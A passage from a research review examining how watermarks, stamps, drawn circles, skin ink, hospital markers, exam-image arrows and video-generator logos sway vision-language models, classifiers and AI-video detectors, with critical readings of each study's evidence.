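Xu and colleagues conclude that a watermark disrupts a model more by what it means than by covering the page. They base this on the comparison between "MARK", "###" and the plain mask, which controls for the effect of covering.

The results don't establish that the meaning of a watermark's text affects the models. "###" disrupted them almost as much as "MARK", although it means nothing in this setting. On text pages, the plain mask harmed mPLUG-DocOwl2, a model designed for documents, more than "MARK" did. A simpler explanation for most of the results is that models have trouble separating one set of characters from another printed over it, whatever the characters mean. A better test of meaning would compare "DRAFT" with a scrambled version of the same letters, in the same type and place.

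Han and colleagues also compared text watermarks with plain rectangles on 200 pages. The text made InternVL fail on 9.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, while rectangles with the same total area made it fail on 2.6%. This difference, too, may come from how the marks are spread over the page rather than from what the text means. At the size tested, the thin strokes of the letters touched 62% of the small areas that the model turns into visual tokens. Rectangles can cover the same number of pixels while touching fewer of those areas.

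Watermarks clearly cause more failures when they cover text. In another comparison, Han and colleagues kept the number of letters and the inked area constant and moved the watermark from the text to the background. InternVL's failure rate fell from 11.7% to 4.1%, and Qwen's from 4.6% to 1.4%. In the background version, only about 1% of the ink lay within blocks of text, so the remaining failures probably came mostly from distraction. InternVL's failure rate also rose with the amount of ink, from 2.7% to 13.8% as the letters grew from 2% to 10% of the page.

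Marks on a page can cause more errors when the page is shrunk. When the researchers limited the longest side to 1,280 pixels, Qwen failed, with the marks added, on 9.1% of the questions it could answer from clean pages of that size, compared with 4.2% at full resolution. That test covered only 96 pages, and InternVL's rate hardly changed.

### Attention and embeddings as explanations

To explain the drops, Xu and colleagues examined attention and embeddings in mPLUG-DocOwl2. They report that watermarks redistribute the model's attention widely over the page and change how it represents the page's content, and they attribute the drops mainly to these two changes.

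Both changes would almost certainly occur even if the model still answered correctly, because attention to the watermark reduces attention to the rest of the page, and changing the pixels changes the embeddings. The analyses would be stronger evidence if the changes were larger on pages where the answer went wrong than on pages where it stayed right. The best evidence would come from restoring the clean embeddings, or blocking attention to the watermark, and checking whether the right answer returns. Another weakness is that the analyses cover only one model, and not the one with the 36% drop.

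Han and colleagues tested how their attack disrupts MinerU2.5, a program that first finds the blocks on a page and then reads each one. Its text error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85 when both steps used the attacked page. The error fell to 0.07 when the program found the blocks on the clean page and read them from the attacked one, but was 0.84 when it found them on the attacked page and read them from the clean one. The attack therefore caused errors mainly by disrupting how the program found the blocks. Han and colleagues didn't run this test on ordinary watermarks, which raised the text error only from 0.055 to 0.064, so the results don't explain that smaller rise.

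### Stamps, seals and status words

A model does best to ignore the marks discussed so far, but ignoring "VOID" across a cheque would be a mistake. The model has to read the stamp and treat the document accordingly.

Developers have worked mostly on reading watermarks. *Watermark Text Pattern Spotting in Document Images* (2024) introduced a dataset and a method for extracting a watermark's words separately from the rest of the page, even when they are faint or nearly vertical. Ordinary text detectors also find the watermark, but they don't separate it from the other text on the page.

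Official seals are harder to read, since their text often runs in a circle over other print. In the *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (2026), the document model GLM-OCR scores 90.5 on seals, Gemini 3 Pro 91.3 and GPT-5.2 58.8. A rival model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, scores 42.2. But its developers report in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) that it has a character error of only 0.138 on their 300 seal images, compared with 0.119 for its successor and 0.382 for the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Each team used a private benchmark, and their results for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 differ so much that neither set of scores is a good guide to how well models read seals in general.

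As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model changes its judgment of a document's validity when a stamp, seal or signature is added to the document, or when "DRAFT", "VOID" or "COPY" is written across it. The available evidence comes from related tests.

The closest one that uses images is by Dessai (2026), in *GradeTrap*. Each image shows a question about a practical trade-off with two defensible answers. A student's answer matches the one that the model usually gives, and a second card shows the other answer. Only the card's heading changes. The prompt tells the model to solve the question independently and to ignore every answer, comment and official key in the image. Three small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the answer on the card at these rates over 45 questions:

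| Heading on the card | Model chose the card's answer |
|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 5.4% |
| Peer review | 7.2% |
| Teacher review | 12.3% |
| Official answer key | 24.9% |

The official heading added 19.5 percentage points compared with the neutral one. The rest of the image stayed the same, so this is much better evidence that the meaning of the text has an effect than the comparison of "MARK" with a mask. Gemini followed the official key in 31% of trials and Claude in 35%, but GPT did so in only 9%. Because both answers were defensible, the test measures how often models obey a label against instructions, not how often they make factual mistakes.

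A text-only test comes closer to the question of validity. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges to check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had already replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in one condition they also saw a line from an official-looking record. For 24 of the replaced standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as "in force".

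| Judge | Errors caught without the line | With the wrong "in force" line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could usually see from the documents that the old standard was out of date, but a two-word status stopped many of them from reporting it. Changing the status to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the status as an unverified note from an automated tagger let every judge except Gemma catch most of the errors it had made them miss, but false alarms also returned. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every error. If models treat a printed "VALID" or "VOID" the same way, an accurate stamp will help them, but a forged one could override what the rest of the page shows. Nobody seems to have tested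 this with stamps in images.

An official-looking document can make a model more or less likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user dispute a model's correct reading of a medical scan, with or without a fake prescription on a letterhead. With one script, the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. With another, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps because the suspicious document made the model recheck the scan. In 915 conversations, one of the study's four models rejected the prescription while it still held the correct answer, yet in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the effect can't be attributed to the image alone.

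Models are also poor at recognising fake documents. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on screenshots and pictures of paper documents, half of them AI-generated. GPT-5.4 recognised 37.8% of the fakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 55.1%, while all three accepted more than 93% of the real images. The benchmark does not vary stamps, but a forger who adds one is often trying to fool a model that already tends to classify images as real.

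A stamp can be valuable evidence. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) report in *Priced, not passed* that an AI agent, in a simulated audit of Brazilian companies, found all 15 accounting defects that depended on the date in a delivery stamp. A set of fixed rules found none because it could not parse a date with the month written as a word. A rule that could read that format would have removed the agent's advantage. The researchers call the result exploratory, and they did not repeat the audit without the stamps.

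Handwritten corrections also change what a document says. If an accountant crosses out an invoice number and writes a new one beside it, a model that transcribes the printed number gets it wrong. In *When Ink Meets Pixel*, Bhat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 216 financial documents with crossings-out, insertions and arrows, and told the models what the marks meant. On a scale where 1 is a perfect corrected transcription, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60, GPT-4.1 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.81. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on such documents raised its score from 0.65 to 0.83.

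Bhat and colleagues take this as evidence that general models have no mechanism for treating the marks as edits, but GPT-4o is a counterexample. It scored 0.87 on the edited parts alone, about the same as a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task. The main score covers every word on the page, so part of the gain from training may come from better transcription of unedited text.

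## Circles, arrows and ink marks drawn on images

A circle drawn on a picture shows viewers where to look and usually signals that what is there matters. Models can learn to look where the circle is, which makes annotation an easy way to improve their answers. But they can also learn that circled things tend to be significant, and this can lead them to label an ordinary person a criminal or a harmless mole a melanoma.

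### How a red circle directs CLIP

CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture, normally the whole picture. To score only one part, people usually crop out the rest, but this also removes context. If the sofa is cropped out, the caption "the dog to the left of the sofa" no longer helps identify the dog. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) kept the whole picture and drew a thin red circle around the part they wanted to score. They gave CLIP no extra training for this.

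To find the object that a phrase describes, they used four steps:

1. A separate program proposes boxes around the objects in the picture.
2. Software makes one copy of the picture for each box and draws a red circle there.
3. CLIP scores every copy against the phrase.
4. The copy with the highest score, after a correction, gives the answer.

The correction is necessary because some regions, such as faces, score highly with almost any phrase. The researchers therefore subtract each region's average score over all the phrases in the test:

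adjusted score = s(iₐ, t) − (1/n) Σₖ s(iₐ, tₖ)

Here iₐ is the picture with candidate a circled, t is the phrase in question, and t₁ to tₙ are all the phrases. If a circled face scores 0.30 with "man in a red hat" and averages 0.29 over all phrases, its adjusted score is 0.01. Another region that scores 0.27 with the same phrase and averages 0.22 has an adjusted score of 0.05, so it is selected instead.

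The circle helped most clearly with body parts. Given a photograph of a bird, a list of part names and a list of locations, CLIP matched 58.2% of the names to the right location with circles and 25.5% with crops. Random matching gets 8.2%. In a harder version, CLIP had to find the part among points on a grid and got 45.2% right with circles and 21.3% with crops.

The results for whole objects were more mixed. The cropping figures below come from an earlier system, ReCLIP, so other differences between the systems may contribute to the gap.

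| Test set | Cropping | Red circle |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 43.5% | 58.6% |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| RefCOCO+, people | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| RefCOCO+, other objects | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| RefCOCOg, mixed | 57.2% | 58.9% |

The circle raised the score by about 14 points when the target was a person and by less than 2 for other objects. On those other objects in RefCOCO, a version of ReCLIP with hand-written rules for relations such as "left of" scored 47.1%, higher than the circle.

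Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP learned what circles mean from pictures that people had annotated before posting them online. They trained a classifier to spot annotations and ran it on 6 million images from part of CLIP's training data. They then checked the 10,000 highest-scoring images by eye and found 70 with annotations, or about one in every 86,000 images searched. The true number may be higher, since the classifier could have missed some.

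The differences between marks also fit this explanation. Averaged over colours and sizes, CLIP matched 33.5% of the bird parts using circles, 28.3% using arrows, 24.1% using squares and 21.5% using crosses. Red circles worked slightly better than circles in four other colours, although purple is rarer in photographs and should stand out more. The advantage of red was small compared with the variation between circle sizes, so the evidence that shape matters is stronger than the evidence that colour does.

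Other researchers have since used the circle as a research tool. For example, in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) circled parts of an object, or blurred everything else, to find out which description CLIP gives each part.

### What a circle implies about a person

News outlets often circle missing people and suspects. Shtedritski and colleagues took a photograph of a man and a woman, circled each in turn, and had CLIP score four descriptions: "man", "woman", "missing person" and "suspected murderer". CLIP identified the circled person's apparent gender correctly, but the circle also raised the scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer".

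After that single photograph, they measured the effect on 1,000 synthetic faces and 1,352 people cropped from ordinary photographs. CLIP had to match each image to a positive description such as "honest man", a neutral one such as "man", or a criminal one such as "thief" or "suspicious person". The table shows the results for the photographs beside each encoder's score on the bird-part task.

| CLIP encoder | Bird parts matched with circles | "Criminal" labels, no circle | "Criminal" labels, circle |
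|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 19.1% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 22.2% | 23.9% | 56.0% |
| RN50x16 | 30.6% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 58.2% | 29.8% | 47.9% |

The circle raised the share of synthetic faces classified as criminal by 10 to 17 percentage points for the four ViT encoders and lowered it by 5 for RN50x16. These changes are more informative than the shares themselves, because every face had to receive one of the labels, and the last encoder in the table classified 63.9% of the synthetic faces as criminal even without a circle.

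The researchers suggest that CLIP's training data included missing-person reports and police footage with people marked in them. This is plausible and would also explain why circles helped much more with people than with other objects. But the researchers compared only circled and uncircled pictures, so we can't tell whether a blue square would have had the same effect.

If the hypothesis is right, the useful effect and the harmful one both come from captions, which taught CLIP what annotated pictures tend to show. But the two effects don't always occur together. ViT-B/32 was the worst of these encoders at using a circle to find a beak or a wing, yet the circle doubled its rate of criminal labels. RN50x16 used circles somewhat better and showed little of the bias. So a model can learn to associate circled people with crime without learning much about how to use a circle to locate something.

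### Numbers printed on regions

In Set-of-Mark prompting, also from 2023, a segmentation program divides a picture into regions and software prints a number on each one. When a user asks a VLM where the cup is, the model can answer "the cup is 7" instead of estimating coordinates, which VLMs of that period did badly. Its developers reported that GPT-4V, given the numbers but no extra training, outperformed a specially trained model at finding described objects in the RefCOCOg dataset.

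The method depends on the same ability to read that makes typographic attacks possible. A printed number has no association with crime, but it can cover a small object, or a model could mistake it for part of the scene, for instance on a price tag or a scoreboard. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the model what the numbers are and also sending the unmarked picture.

### Ink on skin

Doctors draw on skin with a violet surgical marker, often to show what a surgeon should remove. In a photograph, a classifier receives this ink as pixels, just as it would a circle drawn on the image. Winkler and colleagues tested the ink's effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 skin lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it, and made a third set by cropping the ink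 out of the pictures. A neural network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved in Europe as a medical device estimated how likely each lesion was to be a melanoma.

The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Pictures | Melanomas caught | Harmless moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
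| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the ImageNet watermark study, fell only a little, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles. But the ink raised the scores while the cut-off for a melanoma warning stayed the same, so 41 more harmless moles scored above it. A clinic that inked every lesion could avoid many of these false alarms by raising the cut-off, but if it inked only some lesions, no single cut-off would suit both the inked and the unmarked pictures.

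Because each lesion was its own control, this is strong evidence that the ink caused the extra false alarms. The cropped pictures are a less clean comparison because they produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink. Cropping must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing distracting skin or making the lesion larger in the frame.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training because doctors mark suspicious lesions. Heatmaps also highlighted the ink. As with CLIP's circle, this explanation fits the results, but testing it directly would require training a second network on pictures with equal amounts of ink in both classes.

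### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

A mark can also reveal where a scan was made. Technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray to show left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. The full set contained 158,323 images.

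Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems together. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The combined figure is higher than either of its parts because the AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs here, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to get those pairs right. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

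A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. To test whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two systems | AUC in Indiana |
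|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the network performed about equally well everywhere. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network appeared to perform on images from the hospitals it was trained on. It did worse on images from Indiana in all four cases where disease rates differed between the training hospitals.

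The study is much weaker evidence about the metal tokens themselves. They were among the most influential spots in the heatmaps, but the researchers did not test what happens when the tokens are missing. They also divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Image processing and compression probably leave traces all over a scan, so painting over the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

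Differences between departments can have the same effect. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, which stored images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed: 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

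### Arrows in medical exam questions

Current medical VLMs are often tested on exam questions about images, and many of those images have an arrow pointing to the finding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six collections of such questions in *MedQA-MM*, including image challenges from two leading medical journals. The collections contain 7,706 questions and 13,940 images, in which an AI screen found 4,970 visible markups or overlays.

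Most of these do not reveal the answer. To find those that might, GPT-5.4 applied stricter criteria and kept 856 cases in which an arrow, circle, box or highlight pointed directly to the relevant finding and the question did not need the mark. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the marks from 370 of these cases. Software repainted only the pixels of the mark, and an AI judge rejected edits that left traces or damaged the medical content. This left 200 pairs of images. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and had a minor concern about one.

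Sixteen model configurations then answered each question ten times with each version of the image. The table below shows results for eight of them. The last column gives the share of answers that were right with the mark and wrong without it, counting only answers whose explanation used the mark.

| Model | Accuracy change after removal | Mark-based answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | −3.20 pp | 16.6% |
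| GPT-5.4 mini | −3.55 pp | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | −3.75 pp | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | −1.50 pp | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.40 pp | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 pp | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −0.95 pp | 4.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.05 pp | 1.7% |

Removal lowered scores by an average of a little over 1 point across all sixteen configurations. The largest drop was only seven or eight questions out of 200.

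Models mentioned the marks far more often than they needed them to answer correctly. The two MedGemma configurations cited the mark in 41% of their explanations, yet on average they were very slightly more accurate without it. So a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether a mark changed its answer. The last column of the table also needs care, because models don't answer identically every time and some right answers would have turned wrong anyway. For GPT-5.4, 5.6% of right answers based on the mark turned wrong, but it gained almost as many right answers elsewhere.

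These small effects don't establish that arrows are harmless in general, because many of the questions hardly depend on the image. Across all 7,706 questions, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with everything available and 54.0% with no image. Since the whole image adds less than 9 points, an arrow on it can hardly add many. The wording of the answers mattered more than the arrows did. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the researchers lengthened wrong options so that the right one was no longer the longest.

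The MedQA-MM benchmark is a selection of 1,000 harder questions. Models score only 5.2% on these without the image and 26.6% with it. Removing arrows from questions like these would better test how much the arrows help.

The removal test left out calipers, the small crosses and lines that show how large something is on an ultrasound or other scan. They can reveal an answer that depends on size. The paper also lists projection markers, such as "AP" or "portable", as a possible shortcut, because patients too ill to leave their beds are more likely to have a portable X-ray. It doesn't report how many images have these markers or how much effect they have.

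Printed words that reveal an answer were rarer than arrows but more direct. A further search found 65 high-risk cases. In one, the question is what foreign body is visible in an abdominal X-ray. The answer is a filter, and its brand name appears in the image. Another case includes a table that names the correct type of calcification. The model cited the table and answered correctly, but got the question wrong when given only the text.

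### Marks in the wrong place

The arrows in exam questions nearly always point to the right spot, so removing them measures only how much a correct mark helps. A doctor's mistake, an automatic detector's false alarm or a deliberate forgery could put a mark in the wrong place.

*Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) uses marks to help models interpret medical scans. Its method draws rectangles, ellipses and scribbles on the scans, and can use a detection program to place boxes around a named organ. But the paper's error analysis describes several ways in which marks mislead the model. The model may answer "yes" when asked whether a normal scan shows an abnormality, because the scan has a mark on it. The number of marks may mislead it when it is asked how many abnormalities there are, and it sometimes relies on a mark's position when asked where something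 is. It can also overlook marks that are very thin or faint.

The false "yes" resembles the effect of ink on the melanoma classifier. In both cases, the model treats a mark meant to direct attention as a sign of disease. The error analysis is based on examples, so it doesn't measure how common these mistakes are.

A model may answer wrongly even when an image's labels are accurate. In one MedQA-MM question, a girl has a twisted fallopian tube, and the image labels the left ovary and the left fallopian tube. The model mentioned both labels and then wrongly chose a condition that involves both organs. This example doesn't show that the labels caused the error, because the researchers did not report the model's answer after they removed the label that gave away the diagnosis.

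A proper test would show a model each scan in at least three versions: without a mark, with an arrow at the finding, and with the same arrow somewhere else. It should include normal scans too, where any arrow is misplaced. Suppose a correct arrow raises accuracy by g points, a misplaced one lowers it by h points, and a share p of arrows are correct. Then

average effect = p·g − (1 − p)·h

which is positive only if p is greater than h / (g + h). If a correct arrow adds 4 points and a misplaced one costs 20, arrows help on average only when more than 83% of them are correct. The removal test by Wang and colleagues gives an estimate of g for one set of questions, but says nothing about h.

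### When an arrow is legitimate evidence

A model arguably ought to use a doctor's arrow, since the doctor may have examined the patient and seen earlier scans, and a colleague would be foolish to ignore it. Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They note that an arrow sometimes defines the question, as in "What is the structure at the arrow?", and they judge each mark by what its question is supposed to measure. An arrow at the tumour spoils a test of whether a model can find the tumour unaided, but the same arrow may be useful in a hospital.

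How much an arrow should count in a hospital depends on who draws arrows, and when. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the mark = odds before × P(mark | disease) / P(mark | no disease)

In the ink experiment, every lesion in the second set had ink, so both probabilities were 1 and the ink should not have affected the network's predictions. The network wrongly applied an association from its training data that no longer held in this set.

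Suppose instead that a dermatologist inks 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles. Ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. If a lesion's appearance alone suggests a 20% chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 4, the ink raises the chance to 50%. This estimate is correct if the dermatologist's suspicion rests on information the network doesn't have, such as the patient's history.

It becomes an error if the dermatologist wants a second opinion. The 50% already reflects her own suspicion, so it is only partly independent of her view. If she takes it as a judgement of the lesion alone and adds her suspicion again, she gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. For an independent opinion, she should submit a picture taken before she drew on the skin.

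Marks are also least likely to appear on the images that most need a diagnosis, because someone has to find a problem before they can mark it. Zech and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

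## Watermarks on AI-generated video

A video generator can put its logo on every video it makes, whereas a doctor marks a scan when something on it looks suspicious. The logo can therefore help a model tell AI-generated video from real footage, until people start removing logos from AI videos and adding them to real ones.

### Testing detectors with missing and false logos

RobustSora, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that reports erasure and spoofing separately, measures how much video detectors depend on such logos. It contains 6,500 videos. Of these, 3,000 are real and 3,500 come from five generators: Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and KLing. The researchers altered copies of both kinds, which gave them four categories:

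- real videos without a logo
- real videos with a false logo
- AI videos with their original logo
- AI videos with the logo removed

The detectors trained on 2,400 clean real videos and 2,800 AI videos with logos, so they saw no altered videos before the test. The standard test used 600 more real videos and 700 more AI videos of the same two kinds. The erasure task used 700 AI videos with their logos removed, and the spoofing task used 600 real videos with a copy of the Sora 2 logo added. Fifteen people who tried to tell the false logos from genuine ones were right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

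Three of the ten detectors (DeCoF, NSG-VD and D3) were designed for AI-generated video. Four were general video classifiers, and three were VLMs that the researchers trained further for this task. The table shows how many videos of each kind the detectors classified correctly, and the change in percentage points after the logo was removed or added.

| Detector | AI videos, logo present | Logo removed | Real videos, no logo | False logo added |
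|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoF | 73.1% | −6.7 | 78.9% | −7.2 |
| NSG-VD | 71.9% | −5.5 | 77.4% | −6.4 |
| D3 | 69.5% | −6.6 | 74.9% | −7.5 |
| TimeSformer | 72.6% | −7.7 | 78.6% | −8.8 |
| VideoSwin-T | 65.3% | −6.2 | 81.5% | −9.0 |
| MViT V2 | 76.4% | −8.1 | 84.0% | −8.2 |
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | −9.1 | 86.4% | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | −3.7 | 83.4% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | −5.6 | 76.4% | −2.6 |
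| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | −9.4 | 60.2% | −6.7 |

The changes range from −9.4 to +1.6 points and average −6.6. For DuB3D-FF, the best detector on the standard test, the false logo raised the number of real videos wrongly called AI-generated from about 82 to about 133 out of 600. On each task, eight of the ten changes are significant at the 1% level according to the results table, though the paper's abstract gives seven.

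The two Qwen models were the exceptions on both tasks. Removing the logo had a smaller but still significant effect on them (at the 5% level), and adding a false one had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that they resist spoofing. The smaller model called most videos real, including nearly three-quarters of the AI videos with logos, so its answers are of little use for judging the effect of logos. The evidence is better for the larger model, but its 2.6-point drop with false logos narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The paper also gives two different figures for the share of AI videos with logos that the larger model recognised, 57.4% in the main table and 51.8% in another, for what should be the same set-up.

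### How much of the drop is due to the logo

In the control for repair traces, repainting an unmarked patch lowered the scores of the six detectors tested by at most 2 points, while removing the logo lowered them by 5.5 to 9.1 points. Subtracting the control's effect leaves about 4 to 7 points attributable to the logo itself. A second repair tool gave almost the same results.

The logo was still visible in the control videos, so a detector that recognised it could have called a video fake regardless of any damage elsewhere. Repainting part of an AI video that never had a logo would be a stricter test. Still, the repainting traces seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, because they would have to do several times more harm without a logo present.

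The spoofing task has no such control. In the training data, AI videos had logos and real videos had none, so a detector could have learned that any overlay means "fake". The researchers also tried a false KLing logo, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, about 1 point less on average than the Sora 2 logo, but KLing's logo was also in the training data. Testing a television channel's logo would show whether detectors recognise generators' logos or react to any overlay. Detectors that react to any overlay will tend to misclassify ordinary news footage.

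A drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a detector learned to treat a logo as a sign that a video is fake. D3 needs no training, so it can't have learned this from the training videos, yet its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on one task and 7.5 on the other. It judges a video by how its motion changes from frame to frame, and a logo drawn over the frames probably alters the motion it measures.

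### Why Sora 2 had the largest effect

The paper also breaks down the erasure results by generator for four detectors. The figures are again changes in percentage points after the logo is removed.

| Generator | DeCoF | MViT V2 | DuB3D-FF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | −11.1 | −12.6 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| KLing | −7.7 | −7.7 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| Sora | −6.9 | −8.3 | −8.6 | −4.7 |
| Open-Sora 2 | −4.2 | −5.4 | −6.2 | −2.6 |
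| Pika | −3.5 | −5.6 | −6.1 | −3.3 |

The paper's text puts the drop for Sora 2 at 11 to 14 points, but the table shows a drop of 9.7 for Qwen. Sora 2's videos were the easiest of the five generators' for all four detectors to recognise with the logo, but the hardest without it. Someone who tested only videos with logos would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which generator makes the most convincing fakes.

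Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how prominent each logo is. They report that marks were weaker or partly absent in the Pika and Open-Sora 2 videos, which would reduce the effect of removing them. But Sora 2 also supplied 1,070 of the 3,500 AI videos, more than any other generator, so detectors had more chances to learn its logo.

The logo's position may also matter. Software shrank each video and kept only a central square of 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to a detector. For a widescreen video, this leaves about 43% of the frame and cuts off the corners. A logo fixed in a corner would be lost, but Sora 2's logo moves around the frame and would often stay in view. The paper doesn't report how many logos remained visible after cropping.

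Cropping could also explain why the detectors didn't score higher on the standard test. If every AI video had a visible logo and no real video did, a detector that relied only on logos would score 100%, but DuB3D-FF scored 82.4%. The detectors therefore made only partial use of the logos, and a system that processes the whole frame might depend on them much more.

### Retraining without the shortcut

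To break the link between logos and labels in the training data, the researchers retrained the two best detectors using AI videos with their logos removed and real videos with false logos added.

| Detector | AI videos, logo removed | Real videos, false logo |
|---|---|---|
| MViT V2, original training | 68.3% | 75.7% |
| MViT V2, retrained | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| DuB3D-FF, original training | 69.3% | 77.8% |
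| DuB3D-FF, retrained | 73.1% | 81.3% |

Retraining recovered 3 to 4 points on both tasks and did not lower accuracy on AI videos with their original logos. Each kind of added video helped mainly with its own task, so adding only logo-free AI videos will do little to reduce errors caused by false logos. The paper reports a remaining gap of 3 to 4 points to the standard test, but its tables show a gap of about 5 to 6, which means retraining recovered somewhat less than half of the loss.

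Wang and colleagues regard this recovery as causal evidence that detectors learn to use the logos. It supports that view, but part of the gain on AI videos may have another cause. All the added AI videos had gone through the same repair tool as the test videos, so the retrained detectors may have learned to recognise the tool's traces, another shortcut. Testing them on videos repaired with the second tool would have helped to settle this.

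### Models that can read the logo

The RobustSora detectors had to learn from examples that a certain pattern goes with the label "AI-generated". The logo affects large VLMs more, as we would expect, because they can read the word "Sora" and may have learned in training that Sora is a video generator.

VideoASMR-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, tests whether models can recognise AI-generated ASMR videos. ASMR videos show close-ups of actions such as cutting, tapping or brushing, and many people watch them for their relaxing sounds. They suit this test because small errors in texture, physics or sound can reveal a fake. In one Sora 2 video, a knife cuts into a person's hand, and in another, a sliced tomato keeps its shape.

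The models received eight frames from each video, with no hint that a logo might be present. Removing the Sora 2 logo lowered performance by an average of about 30 points. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 53.4% on a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, where guessing would score 50%.

The average hides a sharp split between models. This table gives the share of Sora 2 videos that each model correctly called fake.

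| Model | With the logo | Without the logo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 24.7% |

The average drop across these four models is also about 30 points, but no single model's drop was close to that. The two Gemini models lost 54 and 71 points. The two GPT-4o models lost nothing because they missed nearly all the fakes even when the logo was visible. As with the smaller Qwen model in RobustSora, their stable scores don't show that they are robust.

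The logo also distorts comparisons between generators. The paper ranks generators by how rarely models recognise their videos as fake. Sora 2 comes 11th of 13 entries with its logo and 4th without it, although the videos are otherwise the same.

The study is less well controlled than RobustSora. It has no control for the effect of the repair itself, and the researchers removed watermarks from the real videos too, so it can't show how models respond to a false logo. But a repair effect of a point or two, as in RobustSora, would be negligible compared with drops of 40 to 70 points.

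### Does the reasoning show what the model relied on?

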